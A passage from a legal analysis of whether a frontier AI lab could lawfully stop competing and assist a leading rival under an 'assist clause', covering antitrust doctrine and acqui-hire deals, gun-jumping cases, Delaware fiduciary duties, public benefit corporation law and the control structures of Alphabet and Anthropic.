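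A lab with 25% of the market and willing investors would meet none of these requirements. The last one also conflicts with the promise. Lab B would have to make a genuine effort to find other buyers, and any offer above liquidation value, the most its assets could fetch outside the market, would count as a reasonable alternative. Such a bid from Lab C would therefore defeat the defence, even though the promise is meant to help Lab A. *Epic Fail* (Fishkin, Rafkin and Kuykendall, 2020) explains that even companies in real trouble seldom succeed with this defence.

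Lab B would also find it hard to argue that only its frontier research division was failing. Training new models may lose money, but the agencies would ask whether it brings in revenue elsewhere in the company, and Lab B's products sell largely because it keeps improving its models. The agencies also give little weight to plans that management could have written to make a division look doomed, and a board resolution to stand down would raise that suspicion.

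Lab B could also argue that its market share overstates its future strength. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), where a coal producer had committed most of its reserves under long-term contracts and had little left to compete for new ones. Lab B could make a similar case if it had lost its best researchers or its access to chips. A decision to stop is different because the board can reverse it. The agencies also refuse to treat a company's weak or weakening position as a defence by itself. Fishkin and colleagues nonetheless recommend that merging companies argue directly about the effects on competition instead of claiming that one of them is failing. A pledging lab that had fallen well behind might persuade a court this way, though its withdrawal would also do less to slow the race.

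Finally, the labs could argue that together they would build better or safer models. The agencies consider such benefits only if outsiders can verify them, if they arise in the market where competition is lost, and if the labs could not obtain them without merging. A lower risk of catastrophe would be very hard to verify, and most of the benefit would fall outside that market. The labs would also need to show that doing joint safety work under a contract instead would not be practical.

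### Hiring the team and licensing the models

Instead of buying Lab B, Lab A could hire most of its researchers and license its models. Large technology companies have repeatedly made such deals since 2024. The company that loses its researchers usually survives as a legal entity, often with a smaller business, and its investors receive money through the licence fee. This is probably the most likely form of substantial assistance, because it is quick and the companies can argue that neither has bought the other.

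Microsoft's deal with the chatbot developer Inflection in March 2024 is the best-documented case. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft hired almost all of the team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, and paid separately for a promise by Inflection and its investors not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft also lent some of the hired staff back to Inflection for a transition period.

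The CMA decided this was a merger it could review. The test in UK law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a company's activities. The CMA reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless somebody keeps developing it, so the team is the core of the business. The team could carry on at Microsoft with the plans it had made at Inflection. The CMA added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough even without a licence.

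The CMA then cleared the deal in September 2024. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, drew a very small share of UK visits to chatbot websites, and rivals saw little threat in its emphasis on emotional intelligence. The CMA thought competitors could easily copy any feature that proved popular. Lab B could rely on this decision only if it were a similarly weak competitor. If it had 25% of the market, the CMA would have jurisdiction over its deal too, but would not have the same reasons to clear it.

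US regulators have been slower to reach conclusions. In June 2024, Amazon hired the chief executive and other staff of the AI agent developer Adept and licensed its technology. Two months later, Google rehired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, along with some of their colleagues, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy notes in *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that the FTC investigated both deals and Microsoft's but had brought no enforcement action by May 2026.

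Krishnamurthy compares them to "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young one to stop it from becoming a competitor. Regulators usually have to search internal documents for evidence of that intent. Lab B's published promise would make their work easier, because one of the two things Lab B promises is to stop competing with Lab A.

The largest deal of this kind is now under investigation. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, and hired its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its chief operating officer, Sunny Madra. Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, values the deal at $17 billion, while other reports give $20 billion. In September, Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*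 (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* reports that Nvidia says the arrangement supports innovation and that Groq still operates independently.

The notification rules explain why companies choose this structure. An exclusive licence can count as a reportable acquisition of assets, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, and neither does hiring people. However, the rules also require the agencies to disregard any device adopted to avoid notification and to look at the substance of the deal. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency had begun checking whether companies designed these deals to escape review, according to 许's *规避反垄断审查？*, a Chinese-language summary of the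 *New York Times* report. The summary also says that the Justice Department could fine Nvidia but was not expected to undo the deal, and might still find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

The maximum fine for failing to notify is $54,540 a day, or about $20 million a year. That is roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia paid, so the fine alone would hardly deter anyone. The greater risk for Lab A is a suit under Section 7. The agencies can sue even if the companies never had to notify them of the deal, and there is no deadline for doing so. A judge who ruled against Lab A could order it to give up the licence, but not the researchers.

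### European jurisdiction after Illumina and Towercast

Under its main test, the European Commission reviews a merger if the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in turnover in the EU. A full merger of Labs A and B would probably qualify. A hiring-and-licence deal might not, because the Commission counts only the seller's turnover from what the buyer acquires, and a research team may have no sales of its own. EU law also requires a lasting change of control. Groza and Oudin describe the standard as "decisive influence", which is harder to prove than the US standard of acquiring an asset.

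For a few years the Commission got around the turnover thresholds by encouraging EU countries to refer deals to it even when those countries had no power to review them under their own laws. It used this method to challenge the purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no European sales, by Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept such referrals.

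The ruling came during the Inflection case. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to review Microsoft's deal, which fell below the thresholds. They withdrew their requests after the ruling, and the Commission dropped the matter, although it considered the deal a merger. In November 2024, Germany's competition authority likewise found that such a deal could be a merger under German law, but that Inflection had too little business in Germany for the authority to review it.

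EU countries can still refer deals to the European Commission if they have the power to review those deals themselves, and several have given their authorities the power to call in smaller ones. Italy used such a power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, which the Commission cleared in December 2024. A deal between two frontier labs would attract enough attention that at least one country would probably try to refer it.

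Authorities can also act after a deal has closed. In *Towercast* (2023), a French broadcasting company had bought a competitor in a deal too small for merger review. The Court of Justice held that national authorities and courts may treat such a purchase as an abuse of a dominant position under Article 102 of the EU treaty if the buyer was already dominant and the purchase substantially impedes competition. With 35% of the market, Lab A would probably not be dominant, since the EU courts usually presume dominance only from about 50%. But it could be dominant in a narrower market, or by the time it was close to AGI.

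The Commission is also rewriting its guidelines for judging mergers. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported in September 2026 that officials hoped to finish by the end of the year and would explain how environmental "resilience" can help a deal win approval. That might encourage the labs to ask for similar treatment for AI safety, but the new guidelines would not change which deals the Commission can review.

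In the UK, companies don't have to notify the CMA of a merger, but it can investigate one on its own initiative, as it did with Inflection. Since January 2025, it has also been able to review a deal if one company has at least a third of UK supply and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has some connection to the UK. Lab A could meet both thresholds by itself, even if Lab B's UK business was small.

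### The danger of stopping too soon

Suppose Labs A and B sign a merger agreement and properly notify regulators. If Lab B then immediately stops its training runs because it believes AGI may be two years away, it has probably broken the law. Companies that plan to merge must stay independent until the waiting period ends, and acting as one business before then is called gun-jumping.

In January 2014 Flakeboard agreed to buy three mills from its competitor SierraPine for about $107 million. One of them, a particleboard mill in Springfield, Oregon, competed with Flakeboard's mill in Albany, Oregon. Flakeboard did not want the Springfield mill and insisted that SierraPine close it before the sale. The contract did not require SierraPine to close the mill until the antitrust waiting period had expired, according to the complaint in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v.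 Flakeboard America Limited* (2014).

Within days, a labour issue led SierraPine to think it would have to announce the closure early. Flakeboard could have avoided this by dropping its demand, but it refused. The companies agreed on a press release, and SierraPine stopped production on 13 March, more than five months before the waiting period ended.

SierraPine also gave Flakeboard a list of the mill's customers and what each bought. It delayed the announcement by a day so that Flakeboard's sales staff could prepare. At Flakeboard's request, it told its sales staff to tell customers that Flakeboard would match SierraPine's prices. It also passed on assurances of future jobs at Flakeboard to key sales staff so that they would steer customers there.

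The Justice Department alleged that by closing the mill together, the companies had transferred control of it before the waiting period ended. It also alleged that they had agreed as competitors to reduce output and allocate customers, which it considered illegal per se. The merger did not protect them, because they closed the mill without any assurance that the merger would go ahead.

The companies abandoned the deal in September 2014 after the US Department of Justice raised concerns about a different product, and the Springfield mill stayed closed. They paid $3.8 million in penalties, and Flakeboard surrendered $1.15 million in profit, according to the department's *Justice Department Reaches $5 Million Settlement with Flakeboard*. The penalties would have been higher if the companies had not volunteered evidence. They settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

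Lab B could easily repeat this mistake. A company carrying out the Assist Clause would want to stop competing immediately, transfer its customers smoothly and reassure its researchers about their jobs. SierraPine did all of these things. If a court then blocked the merger, Lab B might already have lost its team and customers, and Lab A would have one fewer competitor anyway.

A more recent case is closer to a pause in training. In January 2025 three oil producers agreed to pay a $5.6 million penalty, a US record for gun-jumping (Gibson Dunn, 2025). The FTC alleged, among other things, that the buyers halted the seller's plans to drill new wells while the agencies were reviewing the deal. Lab B's next training run is much like a planned well, because stopping either takes nothing from customers today but reduces what they can buy later.

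These penalties are small for a frontier lab. Gun-jumping in the US carries the same maximum daily fine as failing to notify. The Commission can impose much larger fines, up to 10% of turnover, the same limit as under Article 101. It fined Illumina €432 million for completing its purchase of Grail too early, and withdrew the fine only because it had lacked jurisdiction over the deal. In the US, a separate claim under the Sherman Act would be a bigger risk to the labs, because customers could seek triple damages for an unlawful agreement to reduce output.

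The waiting period has no exception for emergencies. The agencies can end it early, and might do so if the government wanted the merger, but they do not let companies close part of a deal in the meantime. A contested merger can take a year or more to resolve, which is at least half the time that the Assist Clause's illustration allows before AGI. During that time, the law would require Lab B to keep competing with Lab A. A unilateral pause would be safest if Lab B decided on it, announced it and carried it out before merger talks began, because once talks had started, Lab B would struggle to prove that the decision was its own.

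### If the leader becomes a monopolist

Section 2 of the Sherman Act allows a company to have a monopoly but forbids it to gain or keep one by unfair means. Under *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power and that this power did not come simply from a better product, business skill or good luck. If Lab B leaves the market on its own and its customers move to Lab A, Lab A has not violated Section 2, even if no competitors remain.

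The law is stricter if Lab A buys its position. Grinnell, which sold alarm services, had acquired several of its competitors, and the Court counted this against it. The merged lab in the worked example has 60% of the market. In a 1945 decision against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% is enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% is doubtful and 33% is certainly not enough. Later courts have usually looked for a share above 60%, and for barriers that keep competitors out. Lab A's computing power and research lead might be such barriers, but Labs C, D and E would still hold the other 40%.

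Plaintiffs could also allege that both labs, including Lab B, conspired to monopolise. They would have to prove that the labs specifically intended to create a monopoly. Lab B could answer that it wanted a safer race and had no reason to want another company to have a monopoly. But a plan to ensure that one careful developer reaches AGI first, with nobody close behind, sounds much like an intention to give that developer a monopoly.

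Lab A's antitrust risk may grow if the promise works. In a 1957 case, the Supreme Court allowed the government to challenge the chemicals company du Pont's purchases of General Motors stock, even though the government had sued about thirty years after they were made. The Court judged the threat to competition at the time of the suit. If AGI gave Lab A control of whole industries, regulators could challenge a merger they had once allowed. The FTC challenged Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp years after letting both proceed. Its defeat shows how hard such cases are to win, although the only owner of AGI might face weaker competitors than Meta did.

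### A foreign leading lab

If Lab A were foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review its purchase of Lab B for national security risks, and the president could block the deal. The committee can also review purchases of assets that amount to a business, and some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology. The UK's National Security and Investment Act gives ministers similar powers and requires buyers to notify the government of many purchases of shares in AI companies.

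Export controls could limit help even when it involves no purchase. US rules restrict the supply of advanced AI chips to China, and can restrict cloud access to those chips, or technical support, for certain military uses. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can also count as an export. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Commerce Department said that May that it would rescind the rule. A leading British or Canadian lab would have a reasonable chance of getting the approvals it needed. Lab B probably could not give its weights, chips and staff to a leading Chinese lab without the US government's consent, however careful that lab was.

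## May directors give up the business to help a rival?

Even if every competition authority approved, Lab B could not stand down until its board of directors decided to. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, the directors run the company and the stockholders mostly just elect the directors. Lab B is a public benefit corporation (PBC), but PBC law builds on the ordinary rules, so we first assume it is an ordinary for-profit company.

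### When courts defer to the board

Delaware judges seldom second-guess business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The court upholds their decision if it can find any rational business purpose. Directors lose this protection if a majority of them had a personal interest in the decision, did not inform themselves properly, or acted in bad faith. They must then prove that the decision was entirely fair, which is much harder.

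Lab B's directors could find it hard to meet the requirement to be informed. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent because they had approved a sale of the company at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Lab B's directors would need evidence that Lab A is close to AGI and careful enough to deserve help, and competition law discourages Lab A from sharing the best evidence. However, directors only have to consider the information reasonably available to them, so they could rely on published results, outside evaluators and their own researchers, and record why they could not get more.

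Directors' personal interests are most likely to matter in a hiring-and-licence deal. If most of Lab B's directors are executives who are about to take well-paid jobs at Lab A, a court will not defer to their decision. The same applies to directors who own a lot of Lab A's stock. The safest course is for independent directors to decide without them.

Good faith depends on what the directors were trying to achieve. The best-known limit comes from *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware opinion in a dispute over the classified-ads website craigslist. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the company and ran it largely as a free public service. eBay bought 28.4% of it in 2004 and later launched a competing site. In 2008 the two men adopted a "poison pill", which would dilute the holdings of anyone who acquired a large block of shares, so eBay could no longer sell its whole stake to one buyer.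 They said they wanted to stop a future owner from changing craigslist's culture after they died.

Chancellor William Chandler admired the two men's public spirit but cancelled their poison pill. They had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," Chandler wrote. He also found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing. The court also cancelled a share issue that had diluted eBay's stake, but let the two men keep a change to board elections that took away eBay's power to choose a director, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

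Lab B's promise looks worse than craigslist's policy in one respect, because Lab B would give up a business it already has, to a competitor's benefit, while Newmark and Buckmaster declined to earn extra money. But courts review poison pills more strictly than ordinary business decisions, because directors can use pills to protect their own positions. Chandler wrote that under the business judgment rule the court would not question a rational judgment that charity or higher pay eventually benefits stockholders.

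Lab B's directors could therefore close its training programme if they had a rational business reason and sincerely acted on it. If the minutes recorded that they expected the closure to harm stockholders but benefit humanity, a plaintiff could use them as evidence of bad faith. The directors could then be personally liable, because the clause that protects directors at most companies from damages for carelessness does not cover bad faith.

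Chandler added that nobody could have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected. OpenAI had even more freedom when it wrote the Assist Clause because it was then a nonprofit.

### The best business case

Lab B's best argument is probably that it expects to lose. Suppose it plans to spend $100 billion on training over the next two years, and its researchers give it a one-in-six chance of reaching AGI before Lab A. The directors could reasonably decide to sell cheaper models and save the money. The trigger supports that decision, since it requires that Lab A be more likely than not to succeed soon. This argument would also help Lab B under antitrust law, because it gives Lab B a reason to withdraw without any agreement. But it only works if second place is worth little, and even then it justifies only stopping, not helping Lab A.

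The directors might also point to liability. A rushed model could cause enough harm to bankrupt the company, and Delaware directors have some duty to monitor such risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, for allegedly having no system to oversee food safety. The risk of liability gives a lab's directors good reason to delay a model that fails its safety tests, but a weaker reason to stop building models altogether because another lab is ahead.

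Avoiding a catastrophe seems like a much better reason, but it benefits Lab B itself surprisingly little, even though a catastrophe could destroy the company along with everything else. Suppose Lab B will be worth $500 billion if it keeps racing and no catastrophe happens, and nothing if one does. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.9 × 500 = $450 billion. If its withdrawal cuts the risk to 8%, Lab B must still be worth 450 ÷ 0.92 = $489 billion after withdrawing for its stockholders to break even, so they should accept a loss of at most about 2% of the company's value. Even if withdrawing eliminated the risk entirely, they should accept a loss of at most 10%.

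The same problem limits the liability argument. If a catastrophe caused $10 trillion of damage, Lab B's stockholders could lose no more than their investment, and other people would bear the rest.

If standing down would cost Lab B's stockholders $200 billion, a $250 billion payment from Lab A would give the directors an excellent business case for doing it. But a US court would probably hold a paid withdrawal illegal under antitrust law's per se rule. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) explains that under Delaware law, directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly making it break the law to earn more money. Lab B's board could probably rely on careful legal advice that the deal was lawful, but not on a calculation that the payment would exceed the fines.

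Giving Lab B's most valuable model weights to a profitable competitor for free raises a different problem, because a court could call it waste, an exchange so one-sided that no reasonable businessperson would agree to it. A company may give money to charity, but giving away the weights would be very different. In *Theodora Holding v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware court upheld a gift to a charitable camp partly because it fell within the tax limit for corporate donations, then 5% of taxable income. Publishing some safety research is much easier to defend, because it could attract researchers and reassure customers.

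### Stockholders who own more than Lab B

Avoiding a catastrophe would benefit Lab B's stockholders in ways that the arithmetic above leaves out. It could save their lives and protect the other assets that most of them own. A pension fund with 1% of its money in Lab B might willingly lose that 1% to make the other 99% slightly safer. If the fund also owned stock in Lab A, it might even profit from Lab B's withdrawal.

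James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, made a similar argument in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. Institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them had investments across the whole economy. McRitchie argued that Meta's directors should therefore consider whether the company was damaging that economy, for example by harming teenagers' mental health or spreading misinformation. The directors replied that Delaware law required them to manage Meta for its stockholders as holders of Meta stock.

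Travis Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, agreed with them and dismissed the case. He found that no Delaware decision had stated the rule but that many decisions relied on it. For example, in *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), a company bought back its retired executives' shares for $162.46 each shortly before completing a sale that paid other stockholders about $700 a share. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the directors had no duty to protect the retirees' interests under that buy-back arrangement. Courts also judge takeovers by what the seller's stockholders receive, even though many of those stockholders probably own shares in the buyer and so pay part of the price themselves.

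Lab B's directors are therefore not required to weigh stockholders' other investments, and may do so only if they believe it will make Lab B itself more valuable. The pension fund's wish for a safer economy doesn't meet that test on its own, but it might if the fund would otherwise sell its shares or stop financing the company.

The result can differ if Lab B itself owns stock in Lab A. If it held 15%, for example, its directors could count any increase in the stake's value from Lab A's success as a gain to Lab B. They would then have a much stronger business reason to stand down, but the stake would also make the arrangement more likely to draw an antitrust investigation.

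### Selling Lab B to the leader

A merger with Lab A may impose a stricter duty. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Pantry Pride, an unwanted bidder for the cosmetics company Revlon, offered $56.25 a share and announced that it would beat any bid from Forstmann Little, a private equity firm. Revlon's directors still accepted Forstmann's $57.25 and gave it contractual protections that ended the auction, partly because Forstmann promised to support the price of notes that Revlon had issued to investors.

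The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been disloyal. Once they decided to sell the company, they became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". They could no longer favour the noteholders, and Forstmann could not enforce its protections.

If Lab A offered to buy Lab B for cash, humanity would be in much the same position as the noteholders, because Lab B's directors could not choose Lab A for being more careful if a less careful buyer offered more. They could consider how likely each deal was to close, but this would count against Lab A. Suppose Lab A bids $400 billion and regulators have an even chance of blocking it, while a software company with no frontier models bids $350 billion and faces little opposition. The directors would find it very hard to justify choosing Lab A.

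Not every merger requires directors to seek the best price. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court applied that duty to Paramount's merger with Viacom because Sumner Redstone would control the combined company, even though Paramount's stockholders were to receive mostly Viacom stock. If Lab A had no controlling stockholder and paid in its own stock, Lab B's stockholders would share control of the combined company with its other stockholders, and the business judgment rule would usually apply. If Lab A's founders controlled it, Lab B's directors would have to seek the best price.

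Lab B also needs the approval of stockholders holding a majority of its shares to merge, dissolve, or sell all or substantially all of its assets. Courts read "substantially all" narrowly. In *Hollinger v. Hollinger International* (2004), the court let a newspaper company sell London's *Daily Telegraph* without a stockholder vote, even though the Telegraph business accounted for about half of the company's value.

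By contrast, a pause needs no stockholder vote. The board alone could decide to stop training, dismiss Lab B's researchers and lend its data centres to Lab A. A deal in which Lab A hired Lab B's researchers and licensed its models would probably not need a vote either, because researchers are not assets and Lab B could still use its own models. A court might disagree if the deal left Lab B with almost nothing. Stockholders who opposed the board would have to elect new directors or sue.

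### Promises made by an earlier board

OpenAI's directors published the Assist Clause in 2018, and almost all of them have since left. Lab B's current directors could likewise inherit a promise they would never have made. They may follow it, but they must decide for themselves whether it is still in the company's interest, and they can repeal it like any other policy.

Companies often sign contracts that limit their future boards' choices, such as long leases or promises not to compete with a business they have sold. A new board cannot escape a bad lease by citing its duty to stockholders. But in *QVC*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it requires directors to act against their fiduciary duties. Viacom had tried to enforce a $100 million termination fee and an option on Paramount's stock after QVC outbid it for the company.

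*Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003) went further. NCS, a struggling pharmacy services company, had agreed to merge with Genesis Health Ventures. Its board promised to put the merger to a vote whatever happened, and two stockholders who together held a majority of the votes promised to support it. Omnicare then made a much better offer. The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the board should have kept a "fiduciary out", a clause letting it withdraw from the deal if its duties required.

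Many lawyers dislike *Omnicare*, and later courts have read it narrowly. *QVC* and *Omnicare* also both concerned mergers, so it is uncertain how they would apply to a halt in training. A six-month halt in exchange for access to Lab A's research looks like an ordinary commercial contract. An open-ended promise to abandon the company's main business, on a date and in circumstances that nobody can predict, looks more like the promises in those two cases. Lab B's lawyers would want a fiduciary out, but this would badly weaken the promise, because the directors would be most tempted to use it when standing down was most expensive, which is probably when Lab A would most need them to keep their word.

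The Delaware Supreme Court also protected new boards in *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998). Quickturn's directors had adopted a poison pill with a restriction: if a bidder replaced the board, the new directors could not remove the pill for six months. The court struck down the restriction because Delaware law gives newly elected directors full power to run the company. Since even a six-month restriction was invalid, a board would struggle to bind its successors indefinitely through a resolution.

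The law became more favourable to advance promises in 2024. The investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed with its founder, Ken Moelis, that its board would need his approval for a long list of decisions, including hiring a new chief executive. In February 2024 Laster ruled these terms invalid because they left the board with too little power. Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. Since 1 August 2024, a Delaware company has been able to contract with current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions, or to take them only with someone's consent.

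The legislature exempted pending lawsuits from the change, so the Moelis case continued under the old law. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund that sued had waited too long to challenge a 2014 agreement. The court treated the disputed terms as voidable, meaning they remain in force unless someone challenges them in time. Stockholders who dislike a stand-down contract could therefore be too late if they wait until the trigger is met to object.

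Lab B could use the 2024 amendment by selling a few shares to whoever will enforce its promise. If it sold them to Lab A, the contract would still be an agreement between competitors. A safety charity would be a better buyer because it has no AI business. But the amendment only gives the company the power to make such a contract. The directors still owe their fiduciary duties when they sign it, and a court might refuse to enforce it if carrying it out would breach those duties.

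The promise would be stronger in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Laster wrote in *McRitchie* that a certificate can narrow a company's purpose, limit its directors' powers or redirect their duties. Lab B's certificate could forbid it to train frontier models once an independent panel finds that another lab meets a stated threshold. A later board could not remove this rule without a stockholder vote. But the rule would have to be much clearer than the Assist Clause, since directors who can define "value-aligned" can also decide that no rival qualifies.

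### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Lab B's position is much stronger if it is a PBC again. Its directors must then balance profit against wider interests, so minutes recording that stockholders would lose and humanity would gain are part of the record of that balancing, rather than evidence of bad faith. If the directors believed that standing down would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, they could accept a loss much larger than 2% of the company's value.

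The Delaware PBC statute also protects directors who get the balance wrong. They satisfy their duties if they are informed and disinterested, and if someone of ordinary, sound judgment could approve their decision. Since 2020, a failure to balance properly has not counted as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's certificate says otherwise. Directors will therefore rarely have to pay damages for a sincere mistake.

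Few stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. In a private PBC, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, so if Lab B is worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion of stock. Going public would make such a suit much easier to bring, because the threshold in a listed company is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

The same rules also protect directors who refuse to stand down. A stockholder who wanted Lab B to keep its promise would have to show that no sensible person would have kept competing. Lab B's directors could answer that Lab A might be careless, that three other labs would carry on anyway, or that the world is safer with several leading labs than with one. People of sound judgment hold each of these views. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to members of the public who might benefit, so the people with the most to gain cannot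 sue over how the directors balance the competing interests.

The directors must also consider Lab B's investors. If Lab B gave Lab A everything it owned for nothing, a court might doubt that the directors had balanced the investors' interests against other interests. Their position would be stronger if they kept the existing products on sale, asked a fair price for the data centres, and recorded why a cheaper form of help would not be enough.

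It is less clear how PBC status affects the duty to get the best price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to control the site. Directors of a PBC could have considered more than the price. This follows from the balancing duty, and most lawyers would probably expect Lab B's directors to be able to choose a careful buyer over one offering slightly more. But Delaware's courts do not seem to have settled the question, and they might be less willing to accept that choice if the careful buyer offered half as much.

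A PBC's stated purpose can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit. One director could argue that helping a careful leader serves that purpose, while another could reply that a company that stops developing advanced AI has abandoned it. Stockholders can change the purpose or drop PBC status by a simple majority vote, unless the certificate of incorporation requires a larger one.

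### Who decides at Alphabet and at Anthropic

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If they agree, they can elect the whole board. As controlling stockholders, they may not knowingly vote to harm the company, but they can choose directors who share their view of the AI race.

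Alphabet's directors would have to justify a stand-down as good for Alphabet. Its size makes this easier in some ways. The company earns most of its money from advertising, so it could survive the loss of its frontier research, and it has far more to lose from a disaster than a company that only sells AI models. It could probably sell all of Google DeepMind without a stockholder vote. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so if Anthropic were the leading lab, Alphabet could count the rise in the value of that stake as a benefit. But AI is now built into Search and most of Google's other products, so giving up the next generation of models would put those businesses at risk too.

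Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, shows that a trust and the founders share control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Neither the Trust's stock nor the founders' special share has any claim on profits. Lichtenberg notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that only one of the five classes of stock was for sale.

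Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested, so they would not lose large sums if Anthropic stopped competing. The directors they elect could order a halt in training, and the Trust could replace directors who refused.

However, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the Trust. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" for investors. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. Outsiders could not easily check the terms because, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the certificate in force just before the share sale contained no such override,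 and the trust agreement, which presumably did, was not public.

Insiders now seem to hold the more important power to override the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. If the trustees' directors voted to stand down and the founders disagreed, the employees would therefore have great influence. Many of them presumably joined because they care about safety, but many also own a lot of stock.

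| Decision | Alphabet | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pause frontier training | The board | The board, most of whose members the Trust elects |
| Merge the whole company into a rival | The board, then a vote that the two founders control if they agree | The board, then a vote in which the founders' share carries 50.1% |
| Replace a board that refuses | The two founders, if they agree | The Trust for most directors, and the founders for the others |
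| Sue the directors | Any stockholder, for breach of ordinary duties | For failure to balance, holders of 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less |

A merger at Anthropic would need the support of both the founders and the board, and the Trust elects most of the board. Ordinary investors could not block a merger at either company if the founders were in favour.

Anthropic has disclosed some willingness to put other goals ahead of profit. It tells investors on the cover page of the filing that it must balance their interests against its public purpose. ABC News reports that it has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and that its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. But a company can give away stock and still compete as hard as it can. Mowshowitz titles one section of commentary "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", yet thinks the filing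 understates how much the company would give up for safety.

Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow its progress only if the whole industry does. In the filing, Anthropic presents AI that improves itself as central to its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Its directors would be free to change their minds, but they would first have to explain to new stockholders why the company would stop competing when it had just raised $81.3 billion to do so.

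Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no at Anthropic when its commercial interests conflict with its mission. On paper, the trustees can, though the founders and employees can overrule them. OpenAI's board also had the power to dismiss Sam Altman, but when it did so in November 2023, pressure from employees and investors brought him back within days. A board that tried to close a frontier lab's main business would be asking employees and investors to give up much more.

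## Have companies been held to their founding commitments?

Directors who ignore a founding promise face little risk unless someone outside the board can sue them. OpenAI has faced pressure from two such outsiders. State attorneys general negotiated new terms with it before it restructured in 2025. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and lost at trial in 2026. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a useful comparison because its board secured written protection for the company's social mission before selling the business.

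### How a web page gained legal force

In corporate law, a company's charter is its certificate of incorporation, which directors must obey. OpenAI's Charter is a web page, and it has legal force only if a binding document gives it that force.

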